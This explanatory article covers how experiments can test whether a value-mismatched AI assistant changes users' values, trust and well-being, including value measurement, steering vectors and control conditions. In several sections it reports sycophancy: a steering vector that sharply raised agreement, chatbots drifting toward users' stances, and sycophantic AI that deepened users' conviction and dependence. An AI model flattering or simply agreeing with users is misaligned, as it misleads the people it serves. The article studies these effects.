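# How experiments test whether talking with an AI that holds different values changes people's values, trust and well-being

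## The question and the ideas needed to study it

Experiments on value mismatch test what happens to people who talk repeatedly with an AI assistant whose values differ from their own. An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Its values here are the ones its replies express through the goals they present as worth having, the considerations they raise first and the sort of choice they recommend. The experiments don't need to settle whether a program has values in the way a person does. As of December 2026, no experiment appears to have varied how well an assistant's values match the user's over several weeks and measured the effects on people's values, trust and well-being together. The evidence therefore comes from separate studies that each address part of the question, and a good deal of it is from studies of people influencing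 other people.

Suppose a woman who puts duty to her family first talks over her day every evening with an AI assistant whose replies consistently put personal achievement first. When she mentions that her mother expects her on Sunday, the assistant brings up the management course she could finish that day. When she says she is thinking of turning down a job with long hours, it asks how refusing would affect her career. None of its replies are rude or false. The question is whether, after two months, she has come to rank achievement higher relative to family, whether she trusts the assistant more or less, and whether she is more or less satisfied with her life.

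These are separate questions because the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. She might find the assistant tiresome, trust it less every week and still drift toward its values. Something similar happens between people. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed 89 Dutch students the opinions of unseen strangers, one stranger and one issue at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each extra 10 points of disagreement, the students liked the stranger about 3 points less, also out of 100. Yet the more they had disagreed with a stranger's opinion, the further they moved toward it. The experiment covers only liking and single opinions within 45 minutes, and neither values nor AI, but it shows that disagreement can reduce liking without reducing influence.

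Memory can also produce the same result. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, describes the "sleeper effect," in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people stop connecting it with the reason they had to distrust it. The woman may eventually remember the point about her career and forget that it came from the pushy assistant.

A change in her values could lower or raise her well-being. Suppose achievement rises in her ranking of values but her life stays the same. *The Complexities of "Minding the Gap"*, a study linking values, behaviour and well-being, found that people can suffer when they see themselves failing to act on their values. By that reasoning, she could become less content because her values had changed. Alternatively, she might take the post and enjoy it.

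### Values, attitudes, trust and well-being

A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across situations, such as security, achievement or care for others. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing. The woman's opinion of the management course is an attitude, and she might change it if she learns that the course is free, without changing her values.

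Attitudes draw on values, usually several at once. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory most of this research uses, gives an example from a European survey of more than 35,000 people. Respondents who valued hedonism or universalism tended to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who valued tradition or conformity tended to disagree. So a changed attitude is only weak evidence that a value has changed, and it doesn't show which one.

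The order of a person's values matters more than which values they hold, because most people care about both family and success but differ in which they put first. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when two values they cherish conflict. Asking the woman whether the assistant has changed her values may therefore miss a change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) distinguishes the lasting order of a person's values, which generally shifts over years, from the values active in a particular judgment, which depend on context. An hour of talk about careers will bring achievement to mind, but that alone does not change anyone's lasting priorities.

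Value mismatch is a measured difference between the values a user holds and those an AI expresses. It depends on both the user and the AI, so an assistant that emphasizes ambition would suit an ambitious user well even if it were mismatched with others.

Trust means willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance means using the system's advice or text. The woman may report little trust in the assistant and still paste its draft into an email to her boss because it is late and the draft is ready. Subjective well-being combines a person's evaluation of her own life, called life satisfaction, with her positive and negative feelings. A pleasant chat can improve her mood without changing her life satisfaction.

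### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's theory, which originally had ten values, arranges them in a circle according to how they conflict when people act on them. Seeking one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others who need one's time, so achievement and benevolence are far apart. Seeking success fits well with seeking status, so achievement and power are next to each other. A writer in The Psychologist compares distant values to a seesaw, with one falling in importance as the other rises. The ten values form four broad groups, listed here in their order around the circle.

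| Group | Values | Emphasis | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independence, new experience | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own success and standing | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint, keeping things as they are | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of others | Self-enhancement |

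Hedonism, the tenth value, has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. People in those nations differ a lot in which values they rank highest, but much less in which values they find hard to combine.

"Family duty" is not on the list, which matters when designing an experiment around the woman because it could reflect more than one value. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into nineteen narrower values, which the PVQ-RR questionnaire now measures. One is devotion to the welfare of people in one's own group, a form of benevolence. Another is tradition, which includes preserving family traditions. If the woman visits her mother out of care, her leading value is in the group opposite achievement. If she visits because daughters in her family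 always have, it is in conservation, which is opposite openness to change, so an assistant that praises achievement opposes it less directly. An experimenter who recruits "family-first" people without asking which value motivates them has mixed two different mismatches. The size of each mismatch can't be read from the diagram either, because Schwartz and colleagues warn that distances around the circle may be unequal, so the values drawn opposite each other are not always the ones most in conflict.

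The circle also suggests what a real change in values should look like. If achievement has become more important to the woman, power should probably rise a little in her ranking too, and benevolence should fall. If only her answers about achievement jumped, it would look more like she had picked up the AI's vocabulary.

### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Why not just compare people who already use different chatbots? Suppose the users of a career-coaching chatbot score 4.6 out of 6 on the importance of achievement, and the users of a general one score 4.1. The gap of 0.5 has two parts:

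observed difference = effect of the chatbot on its users + difference that would have existed anyway

Perhaps the coaching users would have scored 4.5 without a coach, though nobody can observe that score. In that case, the chatbot added 0.1, and the other 0.4 reflects differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because people seek out partners who resemble them. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) discuss this tendency, called homophily, in *Models of Social Influence*.

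Following the same users over time does not solve the problem. Schwartz notes that people generally give more importance to values their circumstances allow them to pursue. Someone who has just won a promotion may start to care more about achievement and, the same week, download an AI career coach. In a before-and-after comparison, the coach would appear to have caused a change that came from the promotion.

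Random assignment removes the second part of the sum, on average. If a coin flip decides which assistant each participant gets, the assignment is unrelated to promotions, temperament or anything else about them, including things the researchers never thought to measure. The groups, or arms, can still differ by chance, but researchers can estimate how large such differences are likely to be, and they shrink as the arms grow. This is why researchers can claim that the assistant caused a difference.

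Researchers can randomly assign the assistant's values but not the participant's. To support a causal claim, they need to compare family-first people who got the achievement-minded assistant with family-first people who got a different one. Comparing the woman with an ambitious man who got the same assistant would again compare two kinds of people.

Researchers often report the size of a difference as a standardised effect, written *d*, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average). For example, if the average importance of achievement after two months is 4.2 in the mismatched arm and 4.0 in the control condition (the arm that serves as the comparison), with a standard deviation of 0.8, then *d* = (4.2 − 4.0) / 0.8 = 0.25. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the mismatched arm scores higher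 than about 60 per cent of the control arm, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Standardising lets researchers compare results from a six-point scale with results from a hundred-point one. But *d* also depends on who took part. In a group of very similar people with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same 0.2-point difference gives a *d* of 0.5.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, an experiment on source credibility, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Kumkale and colleagues. The meta-analysis found that credible sources changed people's attitudes more than less credible ones did, with a *d* of 0.35 to 0.42 when researchers asked straight after the message. So distrust should slow the woman's drift toward the assistant's values, but an effect of that size gives no reason to think distrust would stop the drift.

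### What social psychology predicts

The oldest expectation is that people move toward whoever they talk to. It goes back to the conformity experiments of Muzafer Sherif and Solomon Asch, whose participants bent their judgments toward those of a group, and modellers later turned it into arithmetic. In the simplest version that Flache and colleagues review, each exchange closes a fixed fraction, μ, of the gap:

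new position = old position + μ × (partner's position − old position)

If the assistant never shifts its own position, then under this formula (1 − μ)ⁿ of the original gap remains after *n* conversations. If each evening's conversation closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap, about 30 per cent of the original is left after 60 evenings. An experiment with a single conversation would detect almost no change, which is the main argument for running such experiments for weeks.

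μ probably does not stay fixed. In a second experiment by Takács and colleagues, pairs of students exchanged opinions and then arguments, and their later shifts were far smaller than their first ones. Some models also add a constant pull back toward a person's starting view, so that her view settles short of her partner's.

Other psychologists expected people to hold their own views more firmly when faced with very different ones. In the social judgement theory of Sherif and Carl Hovland, a view too far from a person's own falls in a zone of rejection, and some later theorists added that it can make the person move further away from it. Takács and colleagues looked for this movement and did not find it. They made some partners less likeable, for instance by revealing that the partner had betrayed the participant in a game. After seeing the partner's opinion, students moved away from it in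 8.7 per cent of those exchanges, against 7.4 per cent of ordinary exchanges, a difference well within chance. In both conditions, most did not move at all.

That is decent evidence against hardening, but it has limits. The less likeable partners scored an average of 57 out of 100 for liking, against 60 for the others, and only about a quarter of their ratings fell below the midpoint of the scale, so in most of these exchanges the student did not dislike the partner. The researchers also kept group labels out of the experiment, whereas much of the earlier support for hardening comes from studies in which the other person belonged to a rival group. Some of the movement toward strangers could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by milder ones. The researchers could not tell how much, because every exchange they analysed involved seeing someone's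 opinion and they had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing one.

Liking and trust have their own line of research. In experiments that began in 1961, the psychologist Donn Byrne had participants fill in a survey of their attitudes and later read a stranger's survey, which the experimenter had doctored to agree or disagree with theirs. Participants liked the stranger more when the answers agreed with their own. Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, pooled 313 studies and found that attraction had a correlation of 0.47 with actual similarity and 0.39 with perceived similarity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Shared values may affect liking more than most other similarities do. Launay and Dunbar (2015), in *Playing with Strangers*, found that shared ethical views and religion were among the consistent predictors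 of liking a stranger, although shared taste in music was another.

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) proposed in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* that people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in the situation. The results of their survey of Zürich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener fitted this idea well. However, a survey cannot establish whether seeming to share values leads to trust, and people may instead assume that those they already trust share their values.

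The remaining prediction is that these conversations change very little. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, explain that values resist change because people are content with the ones they have, which are close to their ideal selves, and because they remember events that fit those values better than events that don't. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years. The order of each person's values at the start correlated with the order at the end by 0.61 on average, and by 0.48 in the youngest generation. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in German data that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before.

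In the Dutch data, the correlation for single values between one survey and the next, one to three years later, was about 0.53, and over the full twelve years it fell only to 0.44. Most of the apparent change had shown up by the next survey, which suggests that it came more from inconsistency in people's answers than from gradual change in their values. Individual scores will therefore change in any experiment, even if the assistant has no effect.

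A finding of no change could also have two explanations. The woman's values may be firm, or the assistant's values may be so far from hers that she stopped listening, as models with a limit on how much disagreement people tolerate would predict. Testing an assistant with values closer to hers could distinguish the two, since it should change her values only if distance was the obstacle.

Values are stable, but they can still change. Russo and colleagues concluded this from a review of 25 experiments that tried to change people's values, mostly with university students. They distinguish a temporary change, in which a cue briefly makes a value more prominent, from a lasting one, which is more likely when the cue comes gradually and repeatedly. An assistant that brings up achievement every evening is a cue of that kind. Only two of the 25 experiments measured values again weeks or months later.

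## Giving the AI values that differ from the user's

To study the family-first woman and her achievement-minded assistant, researchers have to create the mismatch. They measure her values, choose priorities for the assistant, calculate how far they are from hers, make the assistant express them and check that it does. If any step fails, the experiment can appear to show that a mismatch has no effect.

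### Measuring how far apart two sets of values are

The woman should fill in her values questionnaire before researchers assign her an assistant, because an evening of talk about promotions might influence her answers. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how well people think a chatbot understands their values, used the 57-item PVQ-RR as its baseline. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) also used it in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* to fit a chatbot's advice to its user. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person resembles them. Researchers average the items for each of the nineteen values and subtract the respondent's overall average. This matters because a 4.5 for achievement is low for someone whose overall average is 5 but high for someone whose average is 3.5.

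The experimenter then chooses the assistant's profile. Reversing the woman's ranking would give the largest mismatch, but it might produce a combination of priorities that hardly anyone holds. From the profiles of a representative sample of 959 Americans, Poole and Jahanbakhsh picked 152 that differed from one another as much as possible. They aimed to match the chatbot to the user, but an experimenter could use the same kind of bank to find a real person's profile that differs greatly from the woman's.

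Spearman's rank correlation, one of their measures of fit, is easy to convert into a distance. This invented example ranks only five values, with 1 as the most important.

| Value | The woman | Achievement-minded assistant | Family-minded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tradition | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Security | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Achievement | 5 | 1 | 4 |

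For each value, take the difference *d* between the woman's rank and the assistant's, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* values, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squares add up to 34 for the achievement-minded assistant, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7. For the family-minded one they add up to 4, and ρ = 0.8. Subtracting ρ from 1 gives a distance that runs from 0 (the same order) to 2 (the reverse order), so the achievement-minded assistant is 1.7 away from her and the family-minded one is 0.2 away.

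Rank correlation treats a swap between first and second place the same as a swap between eighteenth and nineteenth, although the first swap would change far more of the assistant's advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore also counted how many top values the two profiles shared and calculated Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how the profiles spread their emphasis across all the values. Whichever measure researchers choose, they should assess the assistant's values from its actual replies, because these may not match the profile they wrote for it.

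### Separating mismatch from the kind of person who is mismatched

The simplest design gives everyone the same assistant, but people who share its values may also differ in other ways from people who don't. In an invented example, researchers give everyone an assistant with liberal values and ask how much they trust it, from 0 to 100. Liberals average 70 and conservatives 55. The mismatch in values could explain the gap, or conservatives could trust chatbots less in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers add a conservative assistant and randomly assign half of each group to it.

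| | Liberal assistant | Conservative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal users | 70 | 60 |
| Conservative users | 55 | 57 |

The matched pairs now average (70 + 57) / 2 = 63.5 and the mismatched pairs (60 + 55) / 2 = 57.5, so mismatch lowers trust by 6 points. The other 9 points of the original gap reflect a difference between the users, since liberals average 65 across the two assistants and conservatives 56. If the researchers had used only the conservative assistant, mismatch would have appeared to *raise* trust by 3 points, from 57 to 60.

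The average of 6 also combines two different effects, since mismatch lowers scores by 10 points among liberals and only 2 among conservatives. A good report gives both group figures. The equivalent design for the woman's experiment is to recruit family-first and achievement-first people and randomly assign each person an assistant with one of those two priorities.

Even if researchers draw the assistant's profile at random from a large bank, its distance from the user's values still depends partly on what those values are. Someone with unusual values will be far from almost every profile in the bank, so users at large distances will tend to have unusual values. Researchers therefore have to compare users with similar values who were assigned different assistants.

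### Four ways to set an AI's values

The easiest method is a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's first message. It works with almost any model, including the most capable ones. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a short, targeted prompt matched the assistant's value profile better than one listing all nineteen values. For each question, a second language model scores how relevant each value is (0, 0.5 or 1), and the program multiplies that score by the value's importance in the profile. The prompt then includes the two values with the highest products and an instruction to play down relevant values that the profile ranks low. If the profile has achievement at +1.2 and benevolence at −0.8, a question about Sunday lunch with the user's mother might score 0.5 for achievement and 1 for benevolence. The products are +0.6 and −0.8, so the prompt would promote achievement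 and play down benevolence.

Selective framing changes which considerations the assistant raises without changing its facts. *Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues, gives the example of a user whose job doesn't suit them. An assistant that suggests reshaping the role expresses the value of personal agency, and one that suggests using the job to learn new skills expresses professional growth. Framing is useful in an experiment mainly because both assistants give equally good information, so participants who trust the mismatched assistant less can't be reacting to errors.

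Poole and Jahanbakhsh built material that would suit this method. They had a language model write 1,501 everyday dilemmas in which two values conflict, each with two replies meant to be equally defensible, and used other models to screen out the unbalanced ones. Framing only works when there is a conflict, though. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found value conflicts in only 25 per cent of the requests for personal advice. Participants who choose their own topics might therefore rarely encounter the mismatch in values. Suggesting topics would solve this but make the conversations somewhat less realistic.

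Fine-tuning trains the model further so that the new priorities become part of it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a small add-on for each value, using pairs of replies in which only one reply strongly expressed that value. Combining these add-ons with the targeted prompt gave the best match of all the methods they tried. Self-enhancement values, which include achievement, were the hardest to bring out. An achievement-minded assistant could therefore express its values less strongly than planned, while its family-minded counterpart expresses its own as strongly as intended.

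The fourth method, steering, works inside the model while it writes. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Researchers record the activations for replies that express a value and for replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that goes with the value. They then add it to the activations at one layer:

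new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength. At zero the model behaves normally, and a negative λ pushes it the other way.

A vector may not isolate the value it is named after. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, built vectors for 21 values that organisations want their AI systems to follow, such as confidentiality and innovation. When they contrasted replies that upheld all the relevant values with replies that violated them, the vectors were almost identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.91 and 0.94. In effect, each vector made the model more compliant in general. The researchers then contrasted replies written under a full list of values with replies written under the same list minus one. This reduced the similarity to between 0.09 and 0.45, but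 they still couldn't control each value independently.

Some overlap between values would be acceptable in an experiment based on Schwartz's circle, because an assistant that favours achievement should also favour power a little. *Steering Geometry* (2026) tests whether steering vectors preserve that circle, using almost 26,000 data points that contrast an answer expressing a value with a neutral one. A vector that also made the assistant ruder or more obedient would be worse, since either change could affect trust.

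Steering and fine-tuning require access to the model's internals or its training, which rules out many leading commercial models. They also work best alongside a prompt. In Mittal and colleagues' tests of three small models, prompting and steering together upheld every relevant value in 70 to 75 per cent of scenarios, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for prompting alone.

### Checking the strength of the manipulation

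Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) give the most careful example of setting and checking a dose in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, but they varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user, not its values. The AI sought this relationship through things like humour, simulated emotion and talk about itself. For the open model Llama 3.1 70B, they trained a vector on pairs of replies, so that adding it made the friendlier reply more likely and subtracting it made the more detached one more likely.

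Before using the vector in a four-week trial, the researchers ran a calibration study with 297 people in the UK. Each participant read three ready-made conversations, one steered toward relationship-seeking, one steered away from it and one unsteered, and then had a live conversation with the vector set to one of seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. After each conversation, they rated the AI from 0 to 100 on six scales for relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and three for coherence, such as confusing to clear. Participants also ranked sets of four replies, and four models they talked to at once, from most to least relationship-seeking.

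Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and coherence showed no significant linear trend. The researchers kept strengths between −1 and +1 for the trial. Within that range, most scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model's, but they got worse at the extremes. So participants were probably not reacting to a model that had simply become incoherent or less able.

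As a side effect, the vector made the model much more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 per cent at the lowest strength to 88.6 per cent at the highest, so an effect of "relationship-seeking" could partly be an effect of agreement. This would be an even bigger problem in a study of values, since an assistant that agrees with everything can hardly express values that differ from the user's. A calibration study for the achievement-minded assistant should therefore ask raters about achievement, the opposing values, warmth, agreeableness and competence. As the dose increases, ratings of achievement should rise, ratings of the opposing values should fall, and the other three should stay level.

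Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompts that described the same levels of the trait. An AI grader scored the replies from 1 to 10. Each unit of λ raised the score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 for the equivalent step in prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in prompted GPT-4o. When simulated users asked the AI to change its manner midway through a conversation, the steered model's score shifted by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted models' scores fell by 3.9 to 4.5. Both prompted models are now old, and newer ones may keep to their instructions better, but researchers should test that in the model they plan to use.

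Raters find it harder to judge an AI's values than to judge whether it is warm or cold. One shortcut is to have the AI answer a values questionnaire. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports tests of steered models on two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire and on dilemmas that forced them to put one value above another, which are closer to what a user encounters. Huang and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about a language model from its score on a human values test.

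The alternative is to label the values in the AI's replies, usually with another AI because there are so many replies. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) uses 1,000 short Russian texts, each labelled independently by two people, to make the point that the labelling AI must itself be tested. The automatic detector in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) reached an F1 score of 0.66 on its test data, where 1 would mean no missed values and no false alarms. Human labels are imperfect too. When Mittal and colleagues had two annotators judge whether replies complied with particular values, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The AI judge agreed with each of them somewhat better, at 0.40 and 0.43. A label on a single reply is therefore weak evidence of the AI's values, and researchers should average over many replies and several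 raters who don't know which arm of the experiment a reply came from.

These checks should come before the main experiment. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) describes a preliminary test of whether prompts could control the agents' values, followed by a main experiment that linked similar values to trust. But both parties in the conversations were AI agents, so this link isn't evidence about people.

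### How the mismatch shrinks during a conversation

An assistant that passes every check on the first day may still drift toward its user's values. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured this kind of drift in opinions rather than values. They recruited 266 American adults and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track children by GPS. The control group read a fixed statement against their own view and could search the web. The others debated GPT-4o, instructed to oppose them, for at least ten minutes and five messages. For half of the debaters, the researchers also gave GPT-4o personal details and the opinions they had stated beforehand. Two of the researchers checked the chatbot's opening arguments on all 50 topics and found that every one took the intended side.

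The participants' opinions hardly changed. On a five-point scale, they moved by an average of 0.75 points in the control condition, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, and these differences were well within chance. The figures count movement in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the chatbot's position and people who were just inconsistent. The chatbots' positions moved much more, by 1.19 and 1.48 points. With the standard chatbot, the gap between the two sides shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71 in a single conversation. In 89 of the 166 debates the gap narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

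These numbers have some weaknesses. The researchers assumed the chatbot's starting position from its instructions. They measured its final position by asking it to rate its agreement in light of the conversation, and that rating may not exactly match what its replies had expressed. They also report analysing 259 people, but the three arms add up to 249. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why the gap halved.

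In a study of mismatch, this means that the assistant's values during the conversation differ from the ones the researchers planned. Suppose the woman's assistant starts each evening at a distance of 1.7 and ends at 0.9. If the decline is steady, the average distance is 1.3, and a study that reports 1.7 overstates the mismatch she experienced by about a third. Her conversations may also make drift more likely, because people who talk over their day tell a lot of personal stories. When participants in the debates told a personal story, the chatbot shifted its stance about 40 per cent of the time, roughly as often as when they made a logical argument.

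In ordinary use, too, an AI assistant rarely resisted users' values. Huang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used an AI to label the values in 308,210 conversations with the company's assistant Claude from one week in February 2025, all on subjective matters. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of them, mildly supported them in 14.5 per cent and resisted them in 5.4 per cent. Among conversations where the user expressed values, Claude supported them in about two-thirds and resisted them in about one in twelve. The strongest resistance came mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content, which is very different from a disagreement over family and career.

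Claude also tended to repeat the user's values. When the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 per cent of supportive exchanges but 1.2 per cent of strongly resistant ones. The labels don't show who brought up a value first, and the Claude model that assigned them may have labelled its own kind of helpfulness too often. Still, the pattern suggests that an achievement-minded assistant has to overcome a strong tendency to go along with the user.

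The values a model expresses can vary with its version and the language of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, compares three Claude models in 20 languages, using 309,815 conversations and controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth, while Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth and deference. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. The differences between models were small, at most about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall average, and the four dimensions used to compare them captured only 15 per cent of the variation in expressed values. But a model update during an experiment could change every arm, so researchers should fix the model version and the language. The Decoder reports that the conversations came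 from two weeks in May 2026, so the results describe these models only during that period.

To limit drift within a conversation, researchers can repeat the instructions at every turn or use steering. Simulated requests in the study by Kirk and colleagues suggest that steering still works when a user openly asks for a different manner, but they don't show that it works against weeks of gentle persuasion. Restricting the assistant's memory may also help, since the personalised chatbot in the debates moved further than the standard one, although that difference could be chance. Whatever the method, researchers can label transcripts throughout the study to measure how much mismatch participants actually got.

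### Checking whether users notice

The woman may see her assistant as an ally even if the transcripts show a large distance between their values. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to measure such perceptions. They collected 1,429 questions from earlier questionnaires on subjects such as teamwork and shared understanding, reworded them to fit any AI system, and cut duplicates and irrelevant questions, which left 274. They kept 106 of these after seven experts rated how relevant each one was.

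The researchers then showed each participant one of six scenarios, including ones with a self-driving car, a travel chatbot and a care robot that enforced health goals against its user's wishes. Of 601 usable respondents, 518 remained after careless answers were removed. A factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, produced two groups. Value understanding concerns whether the system grasps what matters to the user and why. Value manifestation concerns whether the system's actions and results reflect what the user wanted. After a test on a new sample, the scale had eight questions for understanding and five for manifestation. Answers within each group were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.9 out of 1.

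Researchers score each part separately and average the two. In the woman's case, the separate scores are more useful than the average. An assistant that identifies her family as her priority but still promotes the management course should score well on understanding and badly on manifestation. One that misses that priority should score badly on both.

Researchers can use the scale to compare arms, or the same arm from week to week, but no norms exist yet for judging whether a particular score is high. The scale also doesn't identify which values the user thinks the AI holds, and a low score can have causes other than values. One of the validation tests compared a travel chatbot that planned a trip to London, England, with one that planned it for London, Ontario, and also ignored the user's wish to travel cheaply. Manifestation differed by 0.96 standard deviations, but most people would call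 the wrong city a mistake rather than a difference in values. In the other test, a careful and a risky self-driving car differed by 0.81 standard deviations, and driving skill could explain part of that. An assistant that shared the woman's values but kept misunderstanding her would probably also score low.

Perceived alignment and trust also overlap. Manifestation correlated at 0.64 with a standard measure of trust in automation, and understanding at 0.60. If participants in the mismatched arm report both less alignment and less trust, the two answers may partly measure the same thing. Most of the evidence for the scale comes from people in the US and UK who watched or read about an AI, rather than from people who had used one for weeks. The researchers made a six-question version, which would suit repeated use, but tested it only on the data they had used to develop the scale.

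Researchers could fill the main gap by asking participants to rank what they think the assistant's priorities are. The rank-correlation formula would then give a perceived distance for each participant, on the same scale from 0 to 2 as the distance in the transcripts. If the distance between the assistant and the woman is 1.7 in the transcripts but 0.4 by her ranking, the assistant has expressed its values and she hasn't noticed how much they differ from hers.

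## Choosing what to compare the mismatched AI with

Once researchers have built the achievement-minded assistant, they have to decide what the other participants will get instead. This choice can change the conclusion, because the effect is measured against that comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give an example in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, although they varied flattery and agreement rather than values.

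Researchers asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly gave them no AI, a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary products like ChatGPT, or the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

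The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no AI. The more sycophantic one narrowed it less, and its result was statistically indistinguishable from having no AI. So the more sycophantic chatbot keeps people further apart if the control is the ordinary chatbot, but has no detectable effect if the control is no AI.

### Five possible controls

| Control | Question the comparison answers | What it leaves mixed together |
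|---|---|---|
| No AI | What does using this assistant do to people overall? | The assistant's values and the time, attention and reflection that any conversation involves |
| AI on an unrelated topic | What does discussing this topic with this assistant do, beyond chatting with an AI? | The assistant's values and the effect of thinking about the topic |
| Fixed text with the same content | Does a conversation do more than reading the same arguments? | The exchange itself, the tailoring to the user and the effort of taking part |
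| Neutral AI on the same topic | What does favouring certain values do, beyond a balanced discussion? | The particular values and the fact of taking a side |
| Value-matched AI | Does it matter whether the assistant's values differ from the user's? | Harm from a mismatch and benefit from a match |

A control group with no AI is useful for testing whether people would be better off without the assistant. But the woman who puts family first would spend 60 evenings talking over her day, and that alone might affect her well-being, as keeping a diary might. The difference in workload can be large, as in the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), where the AI groups had twelve conversations and the group without AI only filled in surveys at the start and end.

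Having the control group chat with an AI about something unrelated controls for the time spent and the novelty of chatting with an AI, but not for the topic. If a participant discusses her career with the mismatched AI every evening while the control group discusses pets, achievement will be on her mind whatever the AI's values are.

Fixed text is hard to match to a conversation because an assistant adapts its arguments to the user. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o, which moved their opinions by 6.1 points out of 100. A conversation with the same model moved opinions 2.94 points further. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so the extra persuasion could have come from the interaction or from seeing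 more arguments. A stricter control would have each participant read the assistant's replies from someone else's conversation.

A neutral AI is difficult to make, and an ordinary chatbot isn't neutral. In Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and its sycophancy was about average compared with 54 other models. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a similar result from an experiment by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or a default chatbot. The default and validating chatbots had similar effects on how much people liked the chatbot, enjoyed the conversation and thought about the problem.

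Ibrahim and colleagues therefore made their neutral AI in two stages. The model wrote a reply, and a second call to a model removed any validating language. Neutral replies still express values, though. An assistant that sets out both sides and leaves the woman to decide promotes self-direction, which is closer to some users' values than to others'. Researchers should measure how far its values are from each user's, as they would for any other assistant.

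The value-matched assistant is the best main control for a study of mismatch, because both groups discuss the same topic for the same time with an assistant that takes a side. Its weakness is that a difference between the groups could come from either assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In its experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than people who used a non-sycophantic one. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, this doesn't show how either group compares with people who talked to no AI. A third arm, with a neutral assistant or none, would help show which assistant was responsible.

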